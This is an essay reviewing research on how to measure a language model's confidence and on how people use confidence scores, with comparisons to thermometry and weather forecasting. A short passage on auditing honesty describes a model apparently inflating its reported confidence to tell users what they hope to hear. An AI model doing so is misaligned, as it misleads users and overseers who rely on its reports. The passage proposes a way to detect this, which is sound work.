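Keeling and Street suggest setting both the temperature and top-p to 1 so that the user no longer distorts the distribution. A temperature of 1 is not arbitrary, because models usually train at that value, and a top-p of 1 draws from all the tokens in proportion to their probabilities. We still need a reason to think that the distribution matches the model's credences.

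Matta and colleagues explicitly assume that the share of samples giving an answer equals the model's credence in that answer, which they call sampling faithfulness. But someone who is 80% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and who wants to be right, will say "Fincher" every time. Matta and colleagues themselves say that a rational agent gives its most probable answer. A model that always did so would have a sampled agreement of 1.0 whatever its credence, which would violate their assumption.

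### From token probabilities to credences

Output probability seems to avoid the sampling problem because it doesn't require drawing any answers. It still needs a rule that connects token probabilities with confidence in a claim. Keeling and Street consider three such rules and reject each with a counterexample.

The simple rule equates the model's credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* with the probability it assigns to "Yes" after the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" But the model can also agree by writing "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and there is no reason to count only one of these words.

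The additive rule counts them all. If $A$ is the set of affirmative tokens and $s$ is the question, then

$$\text{credence} = \sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid s)$$

Treating the model's total probabilities for yes and no as credences fails because the model also gives some probability to irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke". The two totals therefore don't add up to 1, whereas credences in a claim and its denial should.

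The normalised rule removes the irrelevant tokens by dividing by the total for yes and no. With $D$ as the set of tokens that deny the claim,

$$\text{credence} = \frac{\sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid s)}{\sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid s) + \sum_{t \in D} p(t \mid s)}$$

The normalised rule leaves out "triangle" because it expresses no attitude to the claim. But the rule also leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which do express one. If these words were included, the score would have to combine the probability the model gives each word (say, 70% for "Yes" and 12% for "probably") with the confidence that the word expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do this.

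Another objection is that the result depends on wording. A model can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", even though the two questions mean the same thing. Anyone who bases a rule on one wording has to explain why that wording is the right one.

### The typical-case reply

These counterexamples show that none of the rules is exactly right. A defender could reply that a rule may still be nearly right whenever almost all the probability falls on yes and no. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities after the question about Fincher.

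| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.90 |
| Other affirmative words | 0.02 |
| "No" and its synonyms | 0.05 |
| "probably" | 0.02 |
| Irrelevant words | 0.01 |

The simple rule gives a credence of 0.90, the additive rule 0.92 and the normalised rule 0.95 (0.92/0.97). For most purposes the differences are small.

The effect of "probably" has a limit too. Let $N$ be the result of the normalised rule, $h$ the share of hedging words among all the relevant ones, and $v$ the confidence that a hedging word expresses. If the right rule is a weighted average of these, then

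$$\text{credence} = (1-h)N + hv, \quad \text{so} \quad |\text{credence} - N| = h\,|v-N| \le h$$

In the example, $h$ is about 0.02, so ignoring "probably" can't change the result by more than 0.02. Even in Keeling and Street's harder case, if the remaining 18% goes to "No", the credence lies between 0.76 and 0.82 for any value of "probably" from 0.5 to 1, and the normalised rule gives 0.80.

Whether the reply works depends on how much probability the model usually gives to words other than "yes" and "no", which researchers can measure. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B about 160 short texts, each of which fit exactly one of three labels. For example, one sentence might follow from another, contradict it, or do neither. They added up the probability of "yes" and "no", ignoring capitalization, and the median total was 0.968. For a typical prompt, then, synonyms,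 hedges and irrelevant words together received only about 3%.

In 29.8% of questions of the form "Is it true that the label is either A or B?", however, "yes" and "no" together received a probability of less than 0.8. The reply therefore holds for most of the prompts tested but fails for many of this easily recognised form. A user can check the total before relying on the score.

Rewording changes the scores more. When exactly one of three labels applies, "the label is not A" and "the label is either B or C" mean the same thing, but the model's probabilities for the two wordings differed by 0.106 on average. In a separate test, Matta and colleagues found that rephrasing a factual question changed the agreement among sampled answers by an average of 0.163.

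Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, turn this instability into a score. They put a neutral sentence before the question, such as a remark that artists can release an EP in any year of their career, and measure how much the distribution of answers shifts. Unstable answers were more likely to be wrong. Averaged over 16 models, the score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.823 on short factual questions, compared with 0.792 for ordinary sampled agreement. On commonsense questions the figures were 0.722 and 0.643. Part of the motivation was to find out whether answers reflect stable beliefs, but the test was again of correctness.

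The typical-case reply also has a limit. When almost all the probability falls on "Yes" and "No", the three rules agree with one another, but all three may still be far from the model's credence. Suppose training has made a model so agreeable that it puts 0.97 on "Yes" both when asked whether Fincher directed the film and when asked whether Coppola did. Every rule then gives the wrong result, even though very little probability falls on other words.

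### Measuring without a standard

No one can check a confidence score against a model's credence the way a forecaster checks a forecast against the weather, because every way of measuring the credence gives another score of uncertain accuracy.

Early thermometry had the same problem, as Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Checking that mercury expands evenly as it warms requires knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by comparing thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers agreed much better, and Regnault preferred them, although their agreement didn't prove they were accurate.

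Human belief is hard to measure for the same reason. In 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed measuring it by betting. A person's credence in an answer would be the price they consider fair for a contract that pays $1 if the answer is right. Ramsey knew that the method was inexact, since people may dislike betting or care less about each extra dollar. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek later raised the deeper objection that a monk who is indifferent to everything has no betting preferences but could still be more confident of some things than of others.

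As with the monk, it isn't clear that a hypothetical dollar matters to a language model. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) asked three models for fair odds on their own answers to questions about causes. GPT-4-turbo never offered better than even odds, which would suggest a confidence of at most 50%. Yet it reported a confidence of 95 or more out of 100 for 78% of its answers. Pawitan and Holmes note that the models interpreted the word "odds" differently. Bookmakers, for instance, give low odds on likely events. The contradiction may therefore come from how the model interpreted the word, so the bets are weak evidence of its confidence.

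They also measured confidence by persistence, meaning whether a model kept its answer when told to think again. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4-turbo reported a confidence of 100 for every answer but tended to change its answers when told to reconsider. Persistence is also hard to interpret, because a request to reconsider may itself suggest that the answer is wrong.

Several imperfect measures can still provide evidence if their errors are independent. Suppose reported confidence and sampled agreement have a correlation of 0.5 across many questions, sampled agreement and output probability 0.6, and reported confidence and output probability 0.4. If the only thing the three have in common is one underlying quantity, the share of the variation in sampled agreement that comes from that quantity is

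$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.4} = 0.75$$

The same calculation gives 0.48 for output probability and 0.33 for reported confidence. On these assumptions, sampled agreement would be the best of the three, and this comparison doesn't require an independent measurement of the model's credence.

But the calculation can't identify the shared quantity, which might be how familiar the question is or how often the answer appears in the training text. Errors that the scores share also count as agreement. A common error is less likely to explain why an air thermometer and a mercury thermometer agree, because air and mercury expand for partly different reasons. All three scores come from the token probabilities of one model, and Keeling and Street point out that temperature and sampling settings can distort them together. Evidence of a different kind, such as how a model acts on its confidence, would be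 more convincing.

### Do the scores fit together?

Scores that contradict one another also reveal errors, even without a standard to compare them with. If a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim, its credence in the negation should be 0.3. Philosophers call credences coherent if they obey the rules of probability. For each of 480 labels, Li and colleagues asked whether it applied and whether it did not, then checked whether the two probabilities added up to 1. They tested Qwen3.8-27B with output probability and with reported confidence, as well as Jev, a commercial model that answers such questions with a probability instead of text.

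| | Average distance of the total from 1 | "No" to both questions | "Yes" to both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, output probability | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reported confidence | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

Probability given to words other than "yes" and "no" doesn't explain the result for output probability. When Li and colleagues kept only the 465 pairs in which "yes" and "no" together received at least 0.8 of the probability, the average distance was 0.292.

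Ramsey's approach shows the problem with such answers. When the label was "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from another, Qwen's output probability averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". Someone who took these as fair prices for contracts that pay $1 if the statement is true would sell one of each for a total of $0.53. One of the two must pay out, so the seller is certain to lose $0.47.

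If the model has coherent credences, these totals also set a minimum on the measurement error. When two readings should add up to 1 but miss by 0.293, their errors must total at least 0.293, an average of about 0.15 each. The minimum is about 0.06 for Qwen's reported confidence and about 0.03 for Jev. The actual errors could be much larger, because a method that gave every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3 would pass this test perfectly without measuring the model's confidence.

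The two ways of measuring Qwen's confidence also err in opposite directions. On average, the totals were 0.264 too low with output probability and 0.054 too high with reported confidence. At least part of the incoherence must therefore come from the method rather than the model's beliefs. Li and colleagues used one wording for each kind of question and only three-label tasks, so the figures may differ with other wordings or tasks.

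Matta and colleagues ran a broader set of tests, mainly on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons before it answers. They checked whether the model's confidences in all the different answers to a question add up to 1. They also asked two-step questions, such as where the director of *Fight Club* was born. By the product rule of probability, confidence in the full answer should equal confidence that David Fincher directed the film multiplied by confidence in his birthplace.

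| | Reported confidence | Output probability | Sampled agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average departure from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |

A distance of about 5 means that the confidence in different answers to one question typically added up to about 6. This happens if a model gives six different answers in separate runs and is almost certain of each. No single set of credences could produce such reports. Sampled agreement always has a distance of zero, because shares of a sample add up to 1.

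The best-known result from Matta and colleagues compares pairs of questions in which one should be easier than the other. A model that can answer where the director of *Fight Club* was born should also be able to answer where David Fincher was born, so it should be at least as confident about the question that names him. For 31% of the pairs, sampled agreement was higher on the harder question. Matta and colleagues explain that this may happen because the model's credences are incoherent or because the sampled answers don't faithfully reflect them.

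The test itself may also cause some of the violations. Suppose a model is sure that Sofia Coppola directed *Fight Club*, knows where she was born, and has no idea where David Fincher, the actual director, was born. It should be more confident about the birthplace of the director of *Fight Club* than about Fincher's. Its credences are coherent, even though it is wrong about the film. Counting only the questions where the model reliably gets the first step right would remove these cases.

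Chance can also produce violations, because each score came from only 16 answers. If the true shares are 0.7 for the harder question and 0.8 for the easier one, the samples will show the opposite order about one time in five. Matta and colleagues argue that their violations aren't noise, since the effect of rewording grew when they increased the sample from 4 to 16 answers, but that was a different test. In five other models, the share of violations ranged from 14% to 40%, but the published standard errors imply only about 14 to 40 questions per model.

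They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which alone can make the scores violate the product rule even when the model's credences are coherent. For example, a model might have a credence of 0.8 in each of the two steps, and therefore 0.64 in the full answer. If each question has one rival answer, a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.64 into 0.76. The product of the two steps is then 0.89, which is 0.13 above the score for the full answer. The effect is harder to predict for a model that reasons before answering.

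Matta and colleagues' results suggest that a score can be useful without being coherent, although they consider coherence necessary. Reported confidence was near 1 for almost everything, so it departed least from the product rule (1 × 1 = 1) but was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sampled agreement broke the product rule far more and was by far the most useful. Incoherence does harm when a system combines scores from different questions. With Qwen's output probability, a cut-off of 0.5 would reject both a label and its negation in 196 of 480 cases. A user can avoid this problem by always asking in the same form and setting the threshold with labelled cases in that form.

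### What reported confidence predicts

If credences help explain what an agent does, a good measure of a model's credences should predict the model's choices. Kumaran tested this with the experiment described earlier, in which models chose whether to show or withhold answers they had already given. For confidence reported on the ten-class scale, the AUROC for predicting this choice was higher than the AUROC for predicting correctness, by a median of 0.13 across four models and two benchmarks. For output probability, the median difference was 0.02.

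This difference would be unsurprising even if reported confidence were a perfect estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's credences are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it withholds every answer with a credence below 0.5. Its credence then predicts whether it withholds an answer with an AUROC of 1, but predicts whether the answer is correct with an AUROC of only 0.83, because an answer with a credence of 0.7 is still wrong three times in ten. This difference of 0.17 is larger than the one Kumaran found.

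Kumaran recognised this and ran a further test. He treated output probability as a measure of the model's evidence for its answer, and removed the part of reported confidence that output probability could predict. If reported confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. It still predicted whether the model would withhold the answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49.

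The pattern also appeared in four models that reason before they answer. Reported confidence predicted the later choice better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median difference of +0.16. Removing a cautionary sentence from the instructions for that choice made models withhold fewer answers but didn't change the overall result.

Kumaran concludes that reported confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer. This makes it a worse guide to which answers are right, but it is rather encouraging for anyone who wants to measure credences, because a person who firmly believes something false will also report high confidence and act on it. Kumaran accepts that an estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence.

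The results don't establish that the shared factor is a belief. It could be general caution, which would lower the confidence a model reports and make it withhold more answers even if its beliefs stayed the same. Varying the penalty for a wrong answer could separate the two, since a higher penalty should make the model withhold more answers without changing its credences.

Reported confidence is also an incomplete measure of a model's own confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that, in all four models studied, reported confidence and calibrated output probability each helped predict when the model would withhold an answer, even after controlling for the other.

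### Changing the model's internal state

Correlations can't show that a state related to confidence affects what a model does, so Kumaran also examined and altered the activations of Gemma 4 31B. He trained one probe to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict whether the model would later withhold it. Both used activations from just after the answer, before the model had any instructions about withholding. The probe for withholding had an AUROC of 0.94, and the probe for correctness had 0.66. Just before the model began to answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information the probes used appeared as the model produced its answer.

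To change the state, Kumaran averaged the activations for the 100 answers with the highest reported confidence and for the 100 with the lowest. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space. He removed the part of it that overlapped with a similar direction for output probability, then shifted the activations along what remained while the model was choosing whether to show its answer.

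A shift towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. A shift towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15% of its answers before the shift. Shifting along the output probability direction also changed its choices. In Gemma 3, the directions for reported confidence and output probability were too similar to separate, so the finding about reported confidence alone comes from one model.

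This is better evidence than another correlation, because it shows that something connected with reported confidence influences the model's behaviour, as a credence should. But that state may be a decision already made rather than a degree of confidence. Along the direction that best predicted the later choice, the answers fell into two clusters, and the smaller cluster contained about the same share of answers as the model later withheld. However, a probe trained to separate two groups tends to find a direction that splits them, so the clusters alone don't rule out a state that varies by degree.

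### Which uses need the model's own confidence

Someone who checks film credits needs a score that predicts errors, whether or not it measures the model's own confidence. Predicting errors can even conflict with measuring confidence. Suppose a model is 95% sure of each answer in a group, reports 95%, and is right 80% of the time. Recalibration changes the score to 80%, which is more useful for deciding what to check but understates the model's confidence.

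Judging a model's honesty requires knowing its own confidence, which data on right and wrong answers alone cannot establish. A model that reports 95% confidence and is usually wrong may be sincere and mistaken, or it may be overstating its confidence. Predicting what a model will do next requires something similar, because an agent acts on its own beliefs. Reported confidence already seems useful for such predictions, at least for predicting which answers a model will withhold.

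Current methods are too inaccurate for fine judgments about honesty. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the average error in output probability was at least 0.15 if the model's credences were coherent. An auditor who called a model dishonest whenever its reported confidence differed from its output probability by more than 0.1 would therefore misjudge many honest models.

Comparing one measure with itself across two conditions is safer. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still shows when a room gets warmer. An auditor could ask a model for its confidence once neutrally and once after the user has said which answer they hope for. If the reported confidence rises while output probability and the relevant activations stay the same, the model is probably telling the user what they want to hear. This works only if each measure's errors are about the same in both conditions,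 and the effects of rewording give some reason to doubt that they are.

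## Experiments on whether people decide better with imperfect scores

A score that predicts errors well may still be useless to the person it is shown to. They may overlook or misread it. Even if they read it correctly, it helps only if they have a better option than accepting the answer.

This last condition didn't come up in the earlier examples because they assumed that a check always finds the right answer. Suppose a person can't check and can only replace the model's answer with their own. If the model's answer has a 40% chance of being right and theirs has a 33% chance, they should keep the model's. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.4 would correctly indicate that the model's answer is probably wrong, but it wouldn't change what they should do.

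Researchers usually test a score by comparing people who decide alone, people who see the model's answer, and people who see the answer with a score. The benefit of the score is how much better the third group decides than the second. Many experiments leave out one of these groups. Knowing the model's accuracy by itself also helps, because people with a score can outperform people without one and still do worse than the model.

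### What people infer from a model's explanation

Chatbots usually show no score, so people judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' output probabilities, which participants didn't see, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60 when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

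Steyvers and colleagues also had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and participants adjusted their estimates accordingly. The researchers then kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match the output probability, to simulate a model that describes its confidence accurately. In this subset, participants' calibration and discrimination improved.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Picking at random from the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time, so participants knew something about these questions, but not enough to do better than the model. Someone who could look up the answer might have gained a lot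 from the same warning.

Other experiments find that explanations raise people's confidence more easily than their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the model's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and the explanation raised only their confidence. The researchers had told them that the model was right about 76% of the time. If it did that well on these questions, participants would have done far better by always following it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) is an exception. It reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%.

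In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the system's certainty was high, by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

### Scores that are wrong on purpose

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photo showed. Participants gave a first answer, saw a suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The suggestions were right 70% of the time in every group, but the average confidence score differed between groups.

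| Average score shown | Share of suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 |

An error of 10 points in the average score therefore removed about 40% of the gain when the score was too high and 45% when it was too low. These losses are uncertain because each group had only 42 people. The loss from overconfidence, for example, could plausibly be from 1 to 8 percentage points. Unlike in the earlier checking example, underconfidence did as much harm as overconfidence, because people who rejected a suggestion had to rely on their own guess.

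Only 26% of the people shown overconfident scores and 29% of those shown underconfident scores recognised the bias. Nobody had told them which answers were right, so they had little evidence of it. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the scores were too high or too low and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters then recognised the bias. Those with overconfident scores adopted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones, and the results were not significantly better overall. An ideal user would have subtracted 10 points from each overconfident score. The participants also lost trust in the suggestions themselves, which were as accurate as before.

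Everyone in these experiments saw a score, so we can't tell from the results whether a biased score is worse than none. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) included a group that saw only the system's decision. Also showing the system's confidence raised the odds of people following its advice by about 36%. They were more likely to follow wrong advice when the confidence was too high, and less likely when it was appropriate.

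In some experiments, overstated confidence improved people's decisions. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people did better with uncalibrated than calibrated advice. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when a calibrated model's output was adjusted using prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities.

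These results can be consistent with those of Li and colleagues if people differ in how much weight they give to advice. Suppose someone's own answers are right 60% of the time, and they treat every score as if it were halfway between its stated value and 50%. They then treat an accurate score of 65% as 57.5% and wrongly keep their own answer. If the system shows 80% instead, they treat it as 65% and correctly follow the system. But the same exaggeration would mislead someone who takes scores at face value, because they would follow some answers that are less reliable than their own. A developer who wants to exaggerate scores therefore has to know how much users discount them.

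### Trials with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 450 people with a preregistered main analysis. Participants identified objects in photos shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in sentences. They received either no help, a list of the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal prediction set, whose size varies with the model's uncertainty. The lists and sets contained the right answer about equally often.

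The effect sizes below are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among participants.

| Task | Accuracy of the model alone | Average set size | Sets compared with no help | Sets compared with lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All these differences are statistically significant. For emotions, the 0.4 corresponds to 59.1% accuracy with sets and 55.4% with lists. The sets may have helped because their size indicated uncertainty or just because they were shorter, and we can't tell which from this trial. The sets didn't consistently save time.

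The sets improved people's decisions in the trial. On emotions and names, however, people with sets were less accurate than the model alone, so they would have done better by accepting its first answer. On photos, people were more accurate than the model even without help.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results. In its experiment, 600 people each labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. Twelve of the images had severe distortions, such as blur or artificial snow, which made the model much less accurate. The figures are estimated shares of correct labels.

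| Images | No help | Top answer with score | Ten answers with scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Distorted and hard, sets of about 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted and hard, sets of about 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On easy distorted images, people shown prediction sets were the least accurate, at 80%, compared with 90% for people shown a single answer. On the hard images in the last row, the ten answers included the right label only a fifth of the time, and people who saw them did much worse than people without help.

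The ten-answer display still helped overall, despite those failures. Participants labelled about 7 of the 16 images correctly without help and about 10 with predictions. The display lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points on the three images of the kind in the last row, so it must have raised accuracy by an average of about 28 points on the other 13. By the earlier break-even formula, it helps on average unless more than half of the images are of the kind where it lowers accuracy. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, as the experiment did.

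Differences between the two trials probably explain much of the conflict in their results. Cresswell and colleagues used 10 or 20 possible answers and mostly very small sets, and their lists of three had no scores, so only the sets conveyed uncertainty. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the competing displays had scores, and some sets were far too long to read comfortably. Cresswell and colleagues' trial is good evidence that sets are better than fixed-length lists without scores, but it doesn't show that sets are better than scores.

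Users' opinions are a poor guide to which display is best. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to use their display again. Average offers were about $1.70 to $1.84, roughly twice what the displays had added to participants' earnings. Prediction sets raised earnings the most, but the people who used them didn't make the highest offers.

### What a set can offer a person

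A person who wants the best average result can use a calibrated probability to work out which action to take. Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set isn't enough for this, because it doesn't show which of its members is most likely.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 1/2 chance of eczema, 1/3 of psoriasis and 1/6 of melanoma, and then sees a 95% set that contains only psoriasis and melanoma. The doctor might keep the relative odds of those two and give them 95% between them, which makes psoriasis 63% and melanoma 32%. Another doctor might treat the set as a shortlist and give each 50%. A third might remember that patients with this set usually turn out to have melanoma. Only the third accounts for the 95% being an average over all sets, but this requires a long record of past sets and diagnoses. Hullman and colleagues conclude that good use of a set is poorly defined,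 except for cautious users who prepare for its worst member.

A calibrated score is also harder to use correctly when the person has information the model lacks. A 10% chance of melanoma may be right on average for patients whose photos look alike. But if the doctor knows that one patient's mole has recently changed, that patient's chance may be 40%, and acting on the 10% would be a mistake. A doctor who knows nothing beyond the photo will find it hard to do better than following the model, and Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best results in that case. One remedy is to record the person's own estimate and calibrate the score for each combination of the person's and the model's predictions, but this takes more data.

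Hullman and colleagues also criticise judging decisions by how often they turn out to be right. In the earlier biopsy example, a doctor can be right to order biopsies that mostly find no cancer. The main trials above used this measure, counting every mistake equally.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Research on language models includes few experiments with users. Devic and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on uncertainty methods and the 22 benchmarks that at least two of them used. Only two benchmarks, both made up of real Google searches, met the review's three criteria for realism: a connection to a real task, realistic questions, and enough difficulty that people would want help. None of the 22 involved serious consequences for a mistake, and 15 were multiple choice. Of the 19 papers whose methods learn from labelled data, only 10 tested them on data unlike their training data. Devic and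 colleagues want more experiments that compare all three groups of people, and research on whether a lower calibration error leads to better decisions.

The best defence of technical metrics is that they are cheap, repeatable and independent of any one interface. On a task like the emotions one, reliably detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between two methods would take about 300 people per method. Comparing 28 methods, as Vashurin and colleagues did on benchmarks, would take about 8,500 people. Cresswell and colleagues paid 600 participants a total of £1,500, including follow-up tests, so at that rate the comparison would cost about £21,000. That is affordable once, but not for every new model, and it would cost far more with doctors. The result might also hold for only one display, as the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows.

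Metrics can also rule out bad methods, because people can't get information from a score that doesn't contain it. Some systems withhold low-scoring answers automatically, so there is no user reaction to test. Devic and colleagues accept that current metrics may already be useful for such systems.

Devic and colleagues answer that deploying a bad tool costs more than testing it. They cite a sepsis detection tool made by the software company Epic, which performed poorly in practice and lost the trust of hospital staff. But the poor performance came partly from a change in the population, so a technical test on each hospital's own patients might also have revealed it. The example supports testing tools where people will use them more than it supports replacing metrics with experiments.

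Some researchers simulate users instead. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models an expert who always finds the right answer if it is in the set and a guesser who picks from the set at random. On the emotions task, the expert would be right 94% of the time with lists of three and 92% with prediction sets, so a developer who tested only the simulated expert would wrongly choose the lists. The guesser would do better with the sets, as real people did. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses recorded human labels, which reflect people's real mistakes but not how seeing a set would change their answers.

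### What a trial can show about the accuracy needed

To find out how much error users can tolerate, an experiment has to vary the error and include a group that sees the suggestion without a score. Li and colleagues varied the error but had no such group. Suppose the gain with a score falls in a straight line from 11.9 to 7.2 points as the average score rises from 70% to 80%. If people who saw only the suggestion would have gained 9 points, the score stops being useful once it is about 6 points too high. If they would have gained only 5, a score that is 10 points too high is still worth showing.

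Any such limit would apply only to similar people and tasks. In these experiments, members of the public did unfamiliar work for small payments. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues took about 20 minutes and earned 25 cents for each correct label. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which diagnoses were more accurate when AI assistance included confidence scores than when it didn't, so professionals can benefit too. But professionals may know more than the model and be slower to accept its advice.

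The scores and error rates are often artificial too. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which left the models right on only 50% to 63% of them. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct biased or even reversed scores. It used generated scores that would let an ideal observer judge 97% of the answers correctly. The score distributions imply an AUROC above 0.99, while *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives 0.70 to 0.85 as usual for language models on factual questions. A bias that people can learn to correct in the generated scores may be much harder to notice in real ones, which separate right answers from wrong ones less well.

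Short experiments are least informative about rare failures. If a score fails badly in 1% of cases, a participant who sees 16 cases has only a 15% chance of seeing a failure, and one who sees 40 has a 33% chance. Researchers can make failures more common in an experiment, but participants who see them often will probably stay more alert than someone who has seen hundreds of good scores in a row.

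## What the record of practical use shows

Years of ordinary use provide far more cases than a short experiment can. Weather services have compared probability forecasts with outcomes for decades. US hospitals have used a risk score for sepsis since 2018, and biologists have used the confidence scores of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, since 2021. People use all three despite their known faults.

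### Weather forecasts and their outcomes

One rainy day can't confirm or refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Forecasters can test calibration only over many forecasts, as *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) explains. They show the results in a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities.

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the probability that a disturbance will become a tropical cyclone within two or seven days. Diagrams in its *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview* show that the 2025 probabilities were close to the observed frequencies in most ranges. Storms formed more often than forecast at some of the high two-day probabilities and some of the low seven-day ones. One season provides few cases at each probability, so chance may explain part of these differences.

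Most weather probabilities come from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 35 of 50 forecasts exceed 30 degrees, the raw probability of exceeding 30 degrees is 70%. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts warns in *Consideration of Probability* that low probabilities are often too low and high ones too high. Weather services therefore use past errors to adjust the raw probabilities, much as a developer recalibrates a language model's scores.

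### Record heat

Adjustments that work in ordinary weather can fail in extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two machine-learning ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. The study counted how often land temperatures in 2022 broke the local record for the month and hour, and compared that count with the number of records the ensembles' probabilities implied.

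| Ensemble | Observed records per 100 forecast, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, unadjusted | 148 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, adjusted | 72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | about 95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 97 | 9–17% |

The unadjusted ensemble forecast far too few records, and the adjusted one forecast too many. Both were more accurate at a less extreme threshold, the hottest tenth of past temperatures, where the figures were 114 and 89. The adjustment assumes that temperatures follow a bell curve, which seems to give too much probability to record heat.

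The last column is harder to interpret, because even a perfectly calibrated ensemble will miss many records. Suppose the chance of a record is always 1%, and each of 50 forecasts is a fair draw from the temperatures that could occur. About 79% of records would still be hotter than all 50 forecasts. A high figure can therefore mean that records are hard to predict, even if the probabilities are right.

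These results seem to contradict much of the earlier research. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 papers and concluded that physics-based models still had the advantage on record-breaking events. In the largest test it describes, which included 162,751 cases of record heat in 2020 alone, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast beat three machine-learning models at nearly all lead times.

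But those three models give a single forecast instead of a probability, and researchers often train such models to minimise squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is 39, which is below the record even though the chance of breaking it is 50%.

Testing forecasts only on days when a record occurred also leaves out false alarms. Someone who predicted a record every day would never miss one, and the test would show no errors on the other days. Meteorologists call this the forecaster's dilemma. Wessel and colleagues avoid it in their main scores by including the days without records.

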